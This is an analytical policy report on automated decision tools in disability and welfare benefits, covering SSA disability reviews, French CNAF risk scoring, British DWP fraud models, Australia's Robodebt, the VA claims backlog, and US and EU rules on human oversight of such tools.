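Federal law generally requires SSA to review people on SSDI at least every three years unless their condition is permanent. SSA calls this a continuing disability review. After approving a claim, the examiner schedules the next review for 6 to 18 months later if improvement is expected, three years later if it is possible, and five to seven years later if it is unlikely.

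The review takes one of two forms. In a full medical review, an examiner gathers new evidence and decides again whether the person is disabled. The other form, a mailer, is a short questionnaire that the person fills in and returns. A mailer cost SSA $13 in fiscal 2013 and a full review cost $1,031, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2016).

SSA chooses between the two using predictive models that score how likely each person is to have improved. It started using this profiling in 1993 and extended it to adults on SSI in 1996, according to its *2025 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2025). It has separate models for disabled workers, their disabled dependants and survivors, adults on SSI, children on SSI, and people who receive both benefits. SSA (2012) listed the main inputs as age, time on benefits, type of impairment and the number of earlier full reviews.

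People with high scores get a full review if SSA has the staff for it, and those with low scores get a mailer or wait. If the answers on a mailer suggest improvement, SSA orders a full review; otherwise it sets a new review date. SSA gives some groups priority over everyone selected using the models, including children on SSI who are turning 18, whom the law requires it to reassess under the adult rules. GAO estimated that SSA used the models to select 11 to 60 percent of its full reviews each year from 2003 to 2013, depending largely on the budget.

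SSA keeps paying people who have recovered if their scores are too low, and puts people who are still disabled through a full review if their scores are too high. It measures both errors by comparing predictions with results in a sample of about 60,000 full reviews a year. The test works only if the sample includes people with low scores, since SSA would otherwise rarely learn whether they had improved.

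SSA was slower to update the models. A contractor re-estimated them in 2007, which let SSA send 25,000 more people a mailer instead of a full review. The contractor expected SSA to re-estimate them at least every three years, but SSA did not do so until July 2016, after GAO had criticised the delay. By then SSA had changed its codes for cancer, which the models can use as inputs. SSA officials had told GAO that the yearly tests showed no substantial loss of accuracy.

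### Half of the cessations did not survive appeal

SSA calls a decision to end benefits a cessation. Its *Annual Report on Medical Continuing Disability Reviews* for fiscal 2020 tracks each year's decisions through later appeals. The table shows what had happened by February 2021 to disabled workers whose full reviews SSA decided in fiscal 2016.

| Stage | People |
| --- | --- |
| Full medical reviews decided | 259,720 |
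| Cessations | 40,744 |
| Cessations appealed | 27,769 |
| Reversed at reconsideration | 18,167 |
| Reversed by a judge or the Appeals Council | 2,242 |
| Cessations still standing, with no appeal pending | 20,270 |

Appeals reversed 73 percent of the cessations that people appealed, or half of all cessations. By comparison, SSA approves only 16 percent of new claims at reconsideration. One reason for the gap is that SSA generally has to find that a person's condition has improved before it can end their benefits, while a new claimant has to prove the disability. People who appeal a cessation can also make their case to a hearing officer in person.

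GAO reported that SSA's own quality reviewers rated 95.5 percent of cessations as accurate in fiscal 2014, yet appeals later reversed 53 percent of that year's cessations of disabled workers' benefits. Both figures can be correct, because reviewers check a decision against the file, while people can bring new evidence to an appeal. The accuracy rate is therefore a poor measure of how often SSA stops the benefits of someone who still qualifies.

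The rate also leaves out wrong dates, such as the date when benefits should end. Counting them would have lowered it to 93.9 percent. State rates ranged from 78.3 to 100 percent, although some of the samples were too small to be reliable. SSA refused GAO's requests to track date errors and to change its samples to give a reliable rate for every state.

Nearly 13,000 of the disabled workers in the table did not appeal. If even one in five of them would have won, about 2,600 people lost benefits they were entitled to.

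Appeals overturn a smaller share of decisions about children. SSA's *Annual Report on Medical Continuing Disability Reviews* estimates that appeals will reverse 30 percent of all fiscal 2020 cessations. Children account for more than half of that year's cessations.

People can also lose benefits without any finding about their health. If they don't supply the information SSA asks for, SSA suspends their payments and ends their eligibility after 12 months. This happened to 9,884 people in fiscal 2020. Some had presumably gone back to work, and others may have been too ill to respond to the letters.

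### What the savings figures count

SSA completed 1.49 million reviews in fiscal 2020, including 1.03 million mailers. It decided to end benefits for 91,284 people and expected about 65,000 of those decisions to stand. It estimated lifetime savings of $11.3 billion, including Medicare and Medicaid. The reviews cost $703 million, so the estimated savings were about $16 for every dollar spent. The ratio was about 3 to 1 before 1993, and SSA estimates that profiling and mailers doubled the ratio.

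The models account for only part of the current ratio. About 35 percent of the cessations that SSA expected to stand in 2020 involved children turning 18 or babies with low birth weight, whom the law requires SSA to review. The savings also include benefits from wrongful cessations that people never appealed, because SSA counts the benefits it no longer pays whether or not the person still qualified.

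SSA completed 401,198 full reviews in fiscal 2025 and planned 600,000 in each of the next two years, aiming to clear its backlog by the end of fiscal 2028. It estimates that the 2027 reviews will save about $9 per dollar spent, but that figure counts savings over ten years, so it is not comparable to the lifetime ratio. To do more reviews, SSA will probably have to include people with lower scores, and a larger share of those it reviews will still be disabled.

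SSA is increasing its medical continuing disability reviews while moving them from state agencies to a federal unit. In *Social Security Administration Brings Medical Continuing Disability Reviews In-House* (2026), SSA argues that the change will let state agencies concentrate on new claims. In August, Representatives Larson and Davis (2026) asked GAO to examine whether the federal unit's decisions differ from the states' in outcome and accuracy. They also pointed out that state agencies often give these reviews to their most experienced examiners, who train junior staff. A single federal unit might reduce differences between states, but any mistake in its instructions would affect the whole country.

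### Choosing by likely savings

SSA's models rank people by how likely they are to have improved. GAO wanted SSA to also consider how much money ending each person's benefits would save. It gave the example of two SSI recipients, both on $550 a month and equally likely to have improved. Ending payments to "Bob", 43, would save $145,200, compared with $92,400 for "Alan", 51, because Bob would otherwise receive SSI for eight years longer than Alan.

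The choice of ranking can matter a great deal. In a made-up example, 10,000 people are due for review, SSA can afford 1,000 full reviews, and each costs $1,000. The people fall into three groups:

| Group | People | Chance that a review ends benefits | Savings per cessation | Expected savings per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, likely to have improved | 2,000 | 15% | $60,000 | $9,000 |
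| Younger, fairly likely to have improved | 2,000 | 10% | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Unlikely to have improved | 6,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |

If SSA picks people at random, it reviews 200 from each of the first two groups and 600 from the last. If it ranks by likelihood of improvement, all 1,000 come from the older group, and if it ranks by expected savings, all 1,000 come from the younger one.

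| Method | Cessations | People reviewed who keep their benefits | Savings | Savings per dollar spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 62 | 938 | $6 million | $6 |
| Likelihood of improvement | 150 | 850 | $9 million | $9 |
| Expected savings | 100 | 900 | $15 million | $15 |

Ranking by savings brings in the most money. But compared with ranking by likelihood, it finds 50 fewer people who have improved and puts 50 more people who are still disabled through a review. It also places more of the burden on younger people and those with larger payments, because their benefits cost more. Random selection is the least efficient, but it treats everyone alike, and a small random sample is the best way to check whether the scores are right.

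SSA tested the idea by multiplying each person's likely savings by their chance of losing benefits and trying several ways of ranking the results. By August 2020 it had concluded that none would raise total savings enough to justify a change, according to GAO. Real cases may not differ as sharply as the groups in the example. Ranking also matters less when SSA has enough staff to review nearly everyone with a high score.

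### The French risk score

France's national family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), oversees payments to 13.8 million households a month. These payments include housing aid, a minimum income and the disabled adults' allowance (AAH). A predictive model helps choose which households local staff check. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the model scores the risk of an overpayment. CNAF picks other cases at random or because their details conflict with tax or employment records.

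The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net analysed the source code of an older version. A question to the government in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, summarises how it worked. The software gave each characteristic a coefficient, a number that raised or lowered the score, then added the coefficients up and converted the total to a risk between 0 and 1. Low income, unemployment, high rent relative to income, living in a deprived area and receiving AAH while working all raised the score.

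A model of this kind usually converts the total, s, into a risk using the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A household with a total of −3 has a risk of about 4.7 percent. If, for illustration, the coefficient for receiving AAH while working were 0.5, the total would rise to −2.5 and the risk to 7.6 percent. Staff would still be more than 90 percent likely to find no overpayment, but the household could move far up the list for checks.

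The model's prediction that these households are overpaid more often may well have been correct. AAH depends partly on income, so people who also work have to report earnings that can change from month to month, which makes honest mistakes more likely. But disabled people who take a job then face more checks than those who don't, largely because the rules for combining work and AAH are complicated. Simpler reporting would reduce the overpayments without singling anyone out.

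In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations, including Amnesty International France and the disability association APF France handicap, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to overturn CNAF's refusal to stop scoring recipients. The CGT, a trade union federation, joined the case on their side, and France's rights ombudsman has made submissions.

CNAF's brief of 20 January 2026 defended keeping the code of its current model secret. Five days earlier, CNAF had published the code of a new model, in use since that month, and the brief did not mention it, according to a February filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026). The coalition welcomed the publication but said an internal 2025 CNAF study had recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. It wants the French judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer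 would apply across the EU. The case was still pending at the time of the February filing.

CNAF stresses that staff carry out the checks. This answers the charge that a computer decides who owes money, but not the complaint about who gets checked. Random checks could help to settle that complaint, because they show how often working AAH recipients are overpaid when they are not selected by score. If the model selected these recipients three times as often as other people, but random checks found overpayments among them only slightly more often, the coefficient would be too high. The criticism of the AAH variable concerns the older code, so the 2026 model needs its own test.

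### What British fairness analyses found

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model, described in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, to score these requests for fraud risk before paying them. Staff investigate the requests the model flags, which can delay payment. DWP made 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25.

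It has also piloted models that look for undeclared partners, savings and self-employed earnings, and for false housing claims. These models affect people who already receive the benefit, so they resemble SSA's reviews more than the advances model does.

An internal analysis of the advances model found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department concluded there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that analyses of the advances model and several pilots found disparities by reported illness, which the department uses as a stand-in for disability.

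A statistically significant disparity is one that chance is unlikely to explain. With hundreds of thousands of requests, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. As with SSA's fast-track flags, it also matters how often the model is right about each group. If staff find fraud half as often among the disabled applicants it refers as among the other applicants it refers, the disabled applicants are delayed with much less justification.

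Reported illness is also an imperfect measure of disability. New claimants may not yet have told the department about a condition, and the analysis would count them as healthy, which would tend to understate any gap.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analyses of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. DWP published its *UC Advances model fairness assessment* in July 2025. The assessment weighs the disparities against the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the delay to claimants, and describes the analysis as experimental. Weighing these factors is a reasonable way to decide whether to keep a model, but the department is judging its own system, and outsiders can't easily check how it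 did so. When the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, examined the model, the department discussed classified information with it, and the watchdog could not publish the details.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and looked for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. It compared the income recipients reported each fortnight with the tax office's figure for the whole year. It often divided the annual figure evenly across the 26 fortnights and treated any shortfall in the reports as unreported income.

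Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then becomes ill and spends the other half on benefits with no earnings. Her earnings for the year total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no earnings for her 13 fortnights on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if she hid A$13,000. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings are steady all year.

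Compliance officers used to look into such mismatches and could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the difference, sometimes for work done years before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence that the benefits agency refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements, and that some people could not reply because of disability or distress. Others had moved and did not know they had a debt.

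The remaining staff could do little to correct mistakes. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), a parliamentary inquiry heard about a disability pensioner with a brain injury whose case showed that employees could not override the automated process. A welfare rights body told the inquiry that data matching should only be a starting point for an officer's investigation.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) put the amount wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

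SBS reported that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and suggested raising benefit rates instead. Most of the compensation has come through the courts. In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, on top of refunds, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Nobody appears to have published the share of people affected by Robodebt who received the Disability Support Pension. *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, reports that recipients of five payments for students, parents and unemployed people made up about 91 percent of the people in the reviews that found discrepancies between 2016 and 2019. That leaves at most 9 percent for all other benefits, including the disability pension. If the same share applied to the 433,000 victims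 that The New Daily cites, fewer than 40,000 would have been disability pension recipients.

The number of disabled people affected could be much higher, because many do not qualify for the pension and receive unemployment payments instead. In *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a submission from a federation of disability organisations, Rudd (2023) argued that disabled people were probably affected disproportionately, but gave no figure.

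### Protecting people during a check

A mistake in the models that pick claims for fast-track processing makes a claimant wait longer. But by the time of a recheck, the person is usually living on the payment, and many have no savings or job to fall back on. Ending the payment can also end their health cover, since people on SSDI or SSI often get Medicare or Medicaid as a result. A debt does further harm because it covers past years for which the person may no longer have records.

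Continuing payments during an appeal removes much of this harm. SSA lets people keep their benefits through reconsideration and a judge's hearing if they ask within 10 days of receiving the notice. Without that protection, someone on the average SSDI payment would lose about $12,900 during a reconsideration that took 241 days, the 2025 average for all reconsiderations. But the deadline is short, and some people who would have won probably decline the payments because they may have to repay them if they lose. SSA could reduce both problems by continuing payments automatically and asking for repayment only when the appeal was plainly without merit.

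A person needs to confirm the facts of a debt before the agency sends a demand. In the woman's case, an officer would have had to ask her employer for the dates she worked, which would have shown that she owed nothing. The check takes staff time, but the agency can get the records far more easily than someone who left the job years ago. Requiring it also means that an agency can raise only as many debts each week as its staff can support with evidence.

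## Judging whether automation shortened the wait

Veterans now wait about half as long for a decision on a disability claim as they did in January 2025, and VA officials attribute much of the drop to software. It is hard to tell how much of the drop software caused, because the VA also hired thousands of claims processors, made staff work overtime and changed which claims they handled first.

Whether automation shortened the wait affects what the VA should do next. If it did, the VA can probably keep the wait short with fewer staff. If extra staff and overtime did, the wait will grow again as staff leave and overtime ends. Another surge of claims is possible. Thomas noted that the VA is looking into whether PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, cause kidney cancer in veterans.

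### How far the wait fell

The VA's backlog, the number of claims pending for more than 125 days, peaked at about 400,000 in January 2024, according to the VFW. A year later it was 264,717, the starting point that VA officials use in Audacy's *Backlog of veterans waiting for benefits reduced by 57 percent, VA says*. The backlog had therefore already fallen by about 135,000 before the period they usually cite.

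| Date | Backlog | Average days to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 264,717 | 141.5 |
| June 2025 | About 190,000 | 131.8 |
| April 2026 | About 83,000 | 81 |
| July 2026 | Under 70,000 | 78 |
| Autumn 2026 | 52,000 to 65,000 | About 76 |

The last row is an estimate based on two VA statements. On 11 November 2026, VA Secretary Doug Collins said the backlog had fallen by 75 to 80 percent from about 260,000, according to WGAU's *VA Secretary Doug Collins highlights improvements to veterans’ health care and benefits* (2026). According to the VA's October figures, reported by AM 1180 Radio, processing time had fallen by 46 percent.

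The VA claims backlog is now close to its pre-pandemic level. It stayed around 60,000 from 2015 to early 2020, when officials thought the VA probably could not reduce it further, according to Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years* (2026).

In the first half of 2025 the VA's backlog fell by more than a quarter, but the average wait fell by only ten days. The average covers claims the VA has finished, so it stays high while staff clear the oldest ones and drops once they are gone. Some of the later drop in the average therefore resulted from earlier work.

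Managers can also shrink the backlog by finishing claims just before day 125, and lower the average by finishing easy claims first. Reordering the queue in these ways has much less effect on the total number of pending claims, which fell from 923,355 in April 2025, according to *VA Chipping Away at Claims Backlog* (2025), to roughly 600,000 in July 2026. Dividing that 600,000 by the 8,500 or so claims the VA finishes each day gives a wait of about 70 days, close to the official 78. The improvement is therefore not just a result of how the VA counts.

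### What the software could have sped up

Paul Shute, the VA's former automation director, told The War Horse that gathering the evidence, making sense of it and giving the veteran a decision took up about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending. At the January 2025 average of 141.5 days, that is about 122 days. To reach 76 days by shortening only this part, the VA would have had to cut it by more than half.

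Automated Decision Support, the tool that produces summary sheets, can search a file much faster than a person and send a claim straight to a rating specialist. But much of the 122 days is spent waiting for a hospital to send records or a contractor to examine the veteran. Software shortens this wait mainly when it makes the examination unnecessary. The Nimitz Group's *Faster, Better, or Both?* (2026) reports that a VA pilot of software that fills in medical questionnaires from existing records had completed more than 1,000 cases by April 2026, faster than ordinary examinations. That is too few to noticeably affect an average based on 3 million claims.

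Software can also add delay. AFGE, the union that represents VA staff, said in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that many private medical records wait 15 to 30 days for automated screening before a claims processor can see them. It also said that the software sometimes marks claims ready to rate when they are not. A rating specialist who notices has to send the claim back, which staff call a deferral. The union has an interest in keeping work with its members, but the VA could check the 15-to-30-day figure against its own records.

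Staff also cause delays of this kind. According to GovForum (2026), the VA's inspector general found that unwarranted deferrals delayed the sampled claims by an average of 43 days and led to an estimated 7,000 avoidable examinations.

VA officials have explained the smaller backlog in different ways. In July 2026 technology official Robert Orifici told Congress that it was a direct result of better systems and workflows, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*. Three months earlier Margarita Devlin, the senior benefits official, had credited the workforce, technology, targeted overtime and decisions about which work to do first.

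Orifici also said that AI cuts the time to complete a toxic exposure memo by up to 40 percent. The hours the VA reports saving on those memos equal the yearly work of about 26 full-time employees. Automated Decision Support probably saves far more, but the VA does not appear to have published how many claims go through it or how many days it saves on each, and both numbers are needed to estimate its effect on the average wait. If a third of all claims used the tool and each finished 30 days sooner, the average would fall by 10 days, less than a sixth of the actual drop.

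### New staff and overtime

The VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024. Air Force Times reports that it added 9,000 in fiscal 2022 to 2024, enlarging the processing staff by more than a third. At the Boise office, where the VA first tried its automation, the staff grew from 40 or 50 employees in 2019 to about 170 in 2025, according to Jason Anderson, who worked there. A simple before-and-after comparison at Boise would attribute the work of more than 100 added employees to the software.

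Hiring cannot explain all of the rise in completed claims, because the rise continued after hiring nearly stopped. The Veterans Benefits Administration had about 32,000 workers in November 2023, according to Federal Times' *Record workload for VA in 2023 means more hiring in 2024* (2023). It had 29,915 at the end of March 2026, after 11 hires and 1,503 departures in the previous six months, according to a VA workforce report (2026). Completed claims rose from 2.49 million in fiscal 2024 to 3.11 million in fiscal 2026, so each employee now completes roughly a third more. Software could explain that increase, but so could experience, since many trainees from 2023 should now be working at full speed.

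Overtime is easier to examine because the VA stopped requiring it in July 2024 and started again in May 2025 (*VA Processes Record-Breaking Number of Disability Claims This Year*, 2025). The requirement rose from 20 to 25 hours a month, and 25 hours adds about 14 percent to a full-time schedule. The dates on which the VA passed each million claims give a rough measure of its daily output, counting weekends.

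| Period | Claims finished per day | Mandatory overtime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 to 20 February 2025 | 7,000 | None |
| 21 February to late June 2025 | 8,100 | From May |
| Late June to September 2025 | 10,000 | Throughout |
| October 2025 to 2 February 2026 | 8,000 | Off from October to December |
| 3 February to 1 June 2026 | 8,400 | No longer general by mid-April |
| 2 June to September 2026 | 9,200 | Not reported |

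The VA (2025) announced the first of these milestones, MeriTalk reported the February 2026 one and The American Legion (2026) the June 2026 one.

Output was highest in the one period with overtime throughout, and it fell by a fifth when overtime stopped that October. But the drop also coincided with a government shutdown, and winter has more public holidays. Output was lower in summer 2026 than in summer 2025, despite another year of software updates. By then fewer old claims were left, which limits how many the VA can finish.

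Overtime can't fully explain the increase either. Output rose by more than 40 percent between the first and third periods, about three times what 25 extra hours a month would add. It rose 14 percent from one winter to the next. Overtime was off for all of the first winter and part of the second, so some of that 14 percent probably came from software or experience.

Devlin told Congress in April that the VA has not assessed the quality of overtime work separately from that of ordinary work. She agreed that overtime is useful for a temporary surge but not as a long-term strategy.

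### Whether the PACT Act surge faded

Fewer new claims alone probably don't explain why the VA's pending claims fell by 320,000 after April 2025. The PACT Act had brought in a wave of toxic exposure claims, and in February 2025 the VA was still receiving 15.6 percent more claims than a year earlier. It completed 3.11 million claims in fiscal 2026. Even if the entire drop in pending claims came that year, the VA would still have received about 2.8 million new claims, more than it completed in fiscal 2024.

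So the number of claims did not fall much, although the claims may have become easier on average. Staff had to learn new rules for PACT Act claims, and the VA had to redo many pending stomach and bowel claims when it changed the regulations, according to the VFW. This extra work would have decreased over time with or without software.

The backlog also peaked lower than the VA had forecast. One VA estimate was that it could peak at more than 730,000 in 2024, according to a U.S. Congress hearing record, while the VFW puts the VA's initial projection at about 600,000. The actual peak was 400,000, even though more claims arrived than expected. This is some evidence that the VA's measures worked, but it doesn't show whether hiring or automation made the difference, because hiring was already under way as automation spread.

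The backlog fell just as steeply years before Automated Decision Support existed, from a record 611,000 in 2013 to about 70,000 in September 2015. The VFW mainly credits electronic files, which replaced paper ones that a single office had to handle. The VA also hired more staff. The software that helped then moved and stored documents but did not interpret them.

### A comparison that would settle it

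The VA could test this by randomly assigning each claim that passed the eligibility checks for Automated Decision Support either to the tool or to a claims processor who gathers the evidence by hand. Staff would give both groups the same priority. The VA would then compare the days to a decision, the staff hours, and how many veterans came back within a year with another claim or a request for review. Claims that the software failed to finish would have to stay in its group, or the results would include only its successes.

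The trial does not need to be large. If processing times have a standard deviation of 60 days, about 2,300 claims in each group would be enough to detect a five-day difference. The two groups together would equal roughly half the claims the VA finishes in a day.

This design could underestimate the benefit. If the tool saves staff time that they then spend on the other group's claims, both groups speed up. To measure that effect, the VA could introduce the tool for whole groups of conditions or offices in random order. Randomizing by condition would work better, because the National Work Queue, the VA's system for distributing claims, moves work between offices. The VA already plans to extend the tool to more conditions, so it would only have to randomize the order.

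The administration's proposed fiscal 2027 budget includes $130 million for automation and AI in veterans' claims, according to Government Executive. A trial would cost very little by comparison. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reports that Thomas also told Congress a pilot should confirm that a tool works as its supplier says and makes the claims processor's job easier.

The VA's newer measures probably fall far short of this. VA OIG listed unclear metrics as one of the high blood pressure project's faults. The OIG has since closed its recommendation that the VA compare the speed of automated and ordinary claims, but the VA does not appear to have published any results.

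Simply comparing waiting times for automated and other claims would favour the software because it gets the simpler claims. If staff also pick up automated claims first, those claims will finish sooner even if the software does nothing useful.

### Whether the wait moved to reviews and appeals

The VA counts each decision as a separate claim in its average, so the average doesn't show the total wait of someone who has to try several times. John Cordle, the Navy veteran whose rating rose to 80 percent, filed his claim in 2022 and was denied three times before the Board of Veterans' Appeals approved it in late 2025.

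The number of pending higher-level reviews doubled between January 2025 and August 2026, according to NOTUS. The VA now makes about 25 percent more decisions a year than in fiscal 2024, so pending reviews would have risen by about a quarter if nothing else had changed. The rest of the increase comes from veterans requesting reviews of a larger share of decisions, the VA taking longer to complete them, or both.

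Devlin told Congress that the number of appeals has grown but the rate has held at about 11 percent. At the same hearing, she gave a range of 11 to 13 percent. On 3.11 million decisions, the difference between 11 and 13 percent is about 62,000 appeals a year, so a rate that looks steady could hide a considerable rise.

The 11 percent figure also seems incomplete. Veterans filed 685,669 supplemental claims in fiscal 2025, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, equal to 23 percent of the claims the VA finished that year. Some of these concern decisions from earlier years, which may explain part of the difference between the two percentages. If the VA includes supplemental claims in its 3 million completed claims, more than one in five of those may be a second attempt. About half of supplemental claims succeed at least in part, though new evidence can win a claim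 even when the first decision was right.

Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office told The War Horse that appeals have historically risen as the claims backlog fell, because faster processing makes a denial or a mistake more likely. Devlin's steady appeal rate of 11 percent, if correct, would count against her explanation. It would still fit the pattern, because 11 percent of a larger number of decisions is more appeals.

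Even so, extra appeals are unlikely to have cancelled out the time saved. The average first decision now comes about 65 days sooner. If a second round takes 150 days, the share of veterans who need one would have to rise by more than 40 percentage points to erase that gain. A minority of veterans do wait longer. A veteran whom the VA wrongly denies after 76 days and pays after another 150 has waited 226 days, compared with an average of 141.5 days for a correct first decision in January 2025.

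The Board also now requires its top attorneys to draft four decisions a week, up from three. Kate Kovarovic, a lawyer who left the Board in January 2026, said that tired attorneys would miss evidence.

Counts of waiting veterans leave out those whose cases are wrongly recorded as finished. According to U.S. Medicine, an older VA system for tracking appeals closed cases by mistake without notifying the veterans, who were still waiting. Under a proposed settlement, the VA could reopen as many as 90,000 appeals closed between 1995 and 2025.

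The VFW also warned that claims about dependants and pensions get less attention than compensation claims, but it gave no figures for how long they take.

### Social Security's queue

Initial disability claims awaiting a decision at Social Security rose from about 523,000 in 2017 to 1.216 million in July 2024. These totals include every pending claim, even one that arrived the day before, so they are not comparable with the VA's backlog.

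SSA's long-standing fast-track model only reorders the queue, so it could not have kept the queue from growing. IMAGEN, the tool for searching medical records, might have limited the growth, but SSA has not published the results of its speed comparison.

The latest official figure for the Social Security queue is 911,000 claims, at the end of fiscal 2026. SSA receives about 2.2 million claims a year, so the queue equaled about 87 days of new claims in 2017, 202 days in July 2024 and 151 days now. Social Security claimants still face a much longer queue than they did in 2017, while the VA is back near its earlier level.

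SSA credits its "digital-first strategy" for its results in fiscal 2026, including the smaller queue, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that examiners are clearing 13 percent more cases a week. But to shrink the queue by 305,000 in 26 months, state agencies needed to finish only about 6 percent more claims than arrived. A 6 percent fall in applications would have had the same effect without anyone working faster, so the size of the queue alone can't show why it shrank.

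In January 2026, SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Major Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) still listed timely disability decisions and support for the state agencies among SSA's main challenges. The 911,000 figure also leaves out people who have asked for reconsideration. State agencies handle those cases too, so they could shorten the queue counted in that figure by letting the reconsideration queue grow.

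## Requiring a person to sign off each decision

A senior VA claims processor takes an average of about 21 minutes to authorize a decision. Authorizing the 3.11 million claims the VA finished in fiscal 2026 would take about 1.1 million hours at that rate, the yearly work of roughly 520 full-time employees, or less than 2 percent of the benefits staff. Dropping the step would barely shorten the wait for a decision, but the step is worth keeping only if the person who signs catches mistakes that earlier staff or software made.

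Most proposals for controlling automated decisions rely on a person signing off each decision. In July 2026 Thomas told Congress that a "human in the loop" is vital. The phrase means that software only makes recommendations, and a person reviews them and makes the final decision.

### American rules and principles

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025) gave federal agencies new instructions on managing AI. Under these instructions, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people. The budget office presumes that AI is high-impact if it decides requests for critical benefits, determines continued eligibility or detects benefit fraud. A tool can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision.

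Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt seven practices for each high-impact use, or stop using the tool:

1. Test it before deployment.
2. Assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it.
3. Monitor its performance and any harm it does.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
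7. Let users and the public give feedback.

None of these practices requires a person to sign each decision, and agencies decide what oversight is "suitable". They can use their existing appeals process to meet the sixth. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and limited pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, but the memorandum gives claimants no rights.

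The definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The memorandum may therefore cover the part of the VA's survivors' benefits software that reads death certificates but not the part that applies rules to grant claims, even though no employee is involved. The PACT Act's principle against end-to-end automation addresses such grants, but the VA's lawyers read it as aspirational.

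The VA classed 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). MeriTalk counted 138 of the 367 as deployed and 21 in pilots, with the rest in development or retired. The VA was among the agencies that met OMB's April deadline for AI risk management, according to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. Some others reclassified uses or appeared to miss the deadline.

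The inventory also lists an accuracy of 98.12 percent for the tool that pre-fills toxic exposure memos. If that rate is per form, about 3,400 of the 181,000 forms contained an error for a claims processor to catch. If it is per answer, the number of faulty forms could be much higher.

The Social Security Administration's public AI page links to the agency's plan for complying with the memorandum but does not summarise which uses the agency treats as high-impact.

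The National Academy of Social Insurance task force, which has no power over SSA, asked for more than the budget office did. Its four principles are to avoid using AI to limit claimants' rights, give priority to human decision-making, reduce bias, and improve fairness. Under the first, AI should never be the ultimate authority for denying benefits. The task force also proposed five guardrails:

- oversight from inside and outside the agency
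- tools that SSA can explain and outsiders can test
- stricter purchasing rules
- continuous evaluation
- protection of personal data

It also described how software could cause a denial that a person signs. If a tool that searches only for evidence in the claimant's favour finds nothing, the examiner may take that as a reason to refuse. Nobody knows how many denials happen this way. Requiring a person to make every denial would not prevent them, because a person already makes these decisions.

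### European limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. National law can authorize exceptions with suitable safeguards, so a European country could still let software grant benefits on its own. European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from the rule, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result.

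The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it to make a decision. A benefits agency whose staff nearly always follow a score could therefore breach the rule even if an employee signs each decision.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's regulation after Brexit, then loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act left tighter limits in place for decisions that use health data, as most disability decisions do.

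The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough) and override the result. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Like the American memorandum, the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules people wrote. It also exempts some tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile individuals.

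These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 for high-risk systems they already had, so an agency with an older model may have until then to comply.

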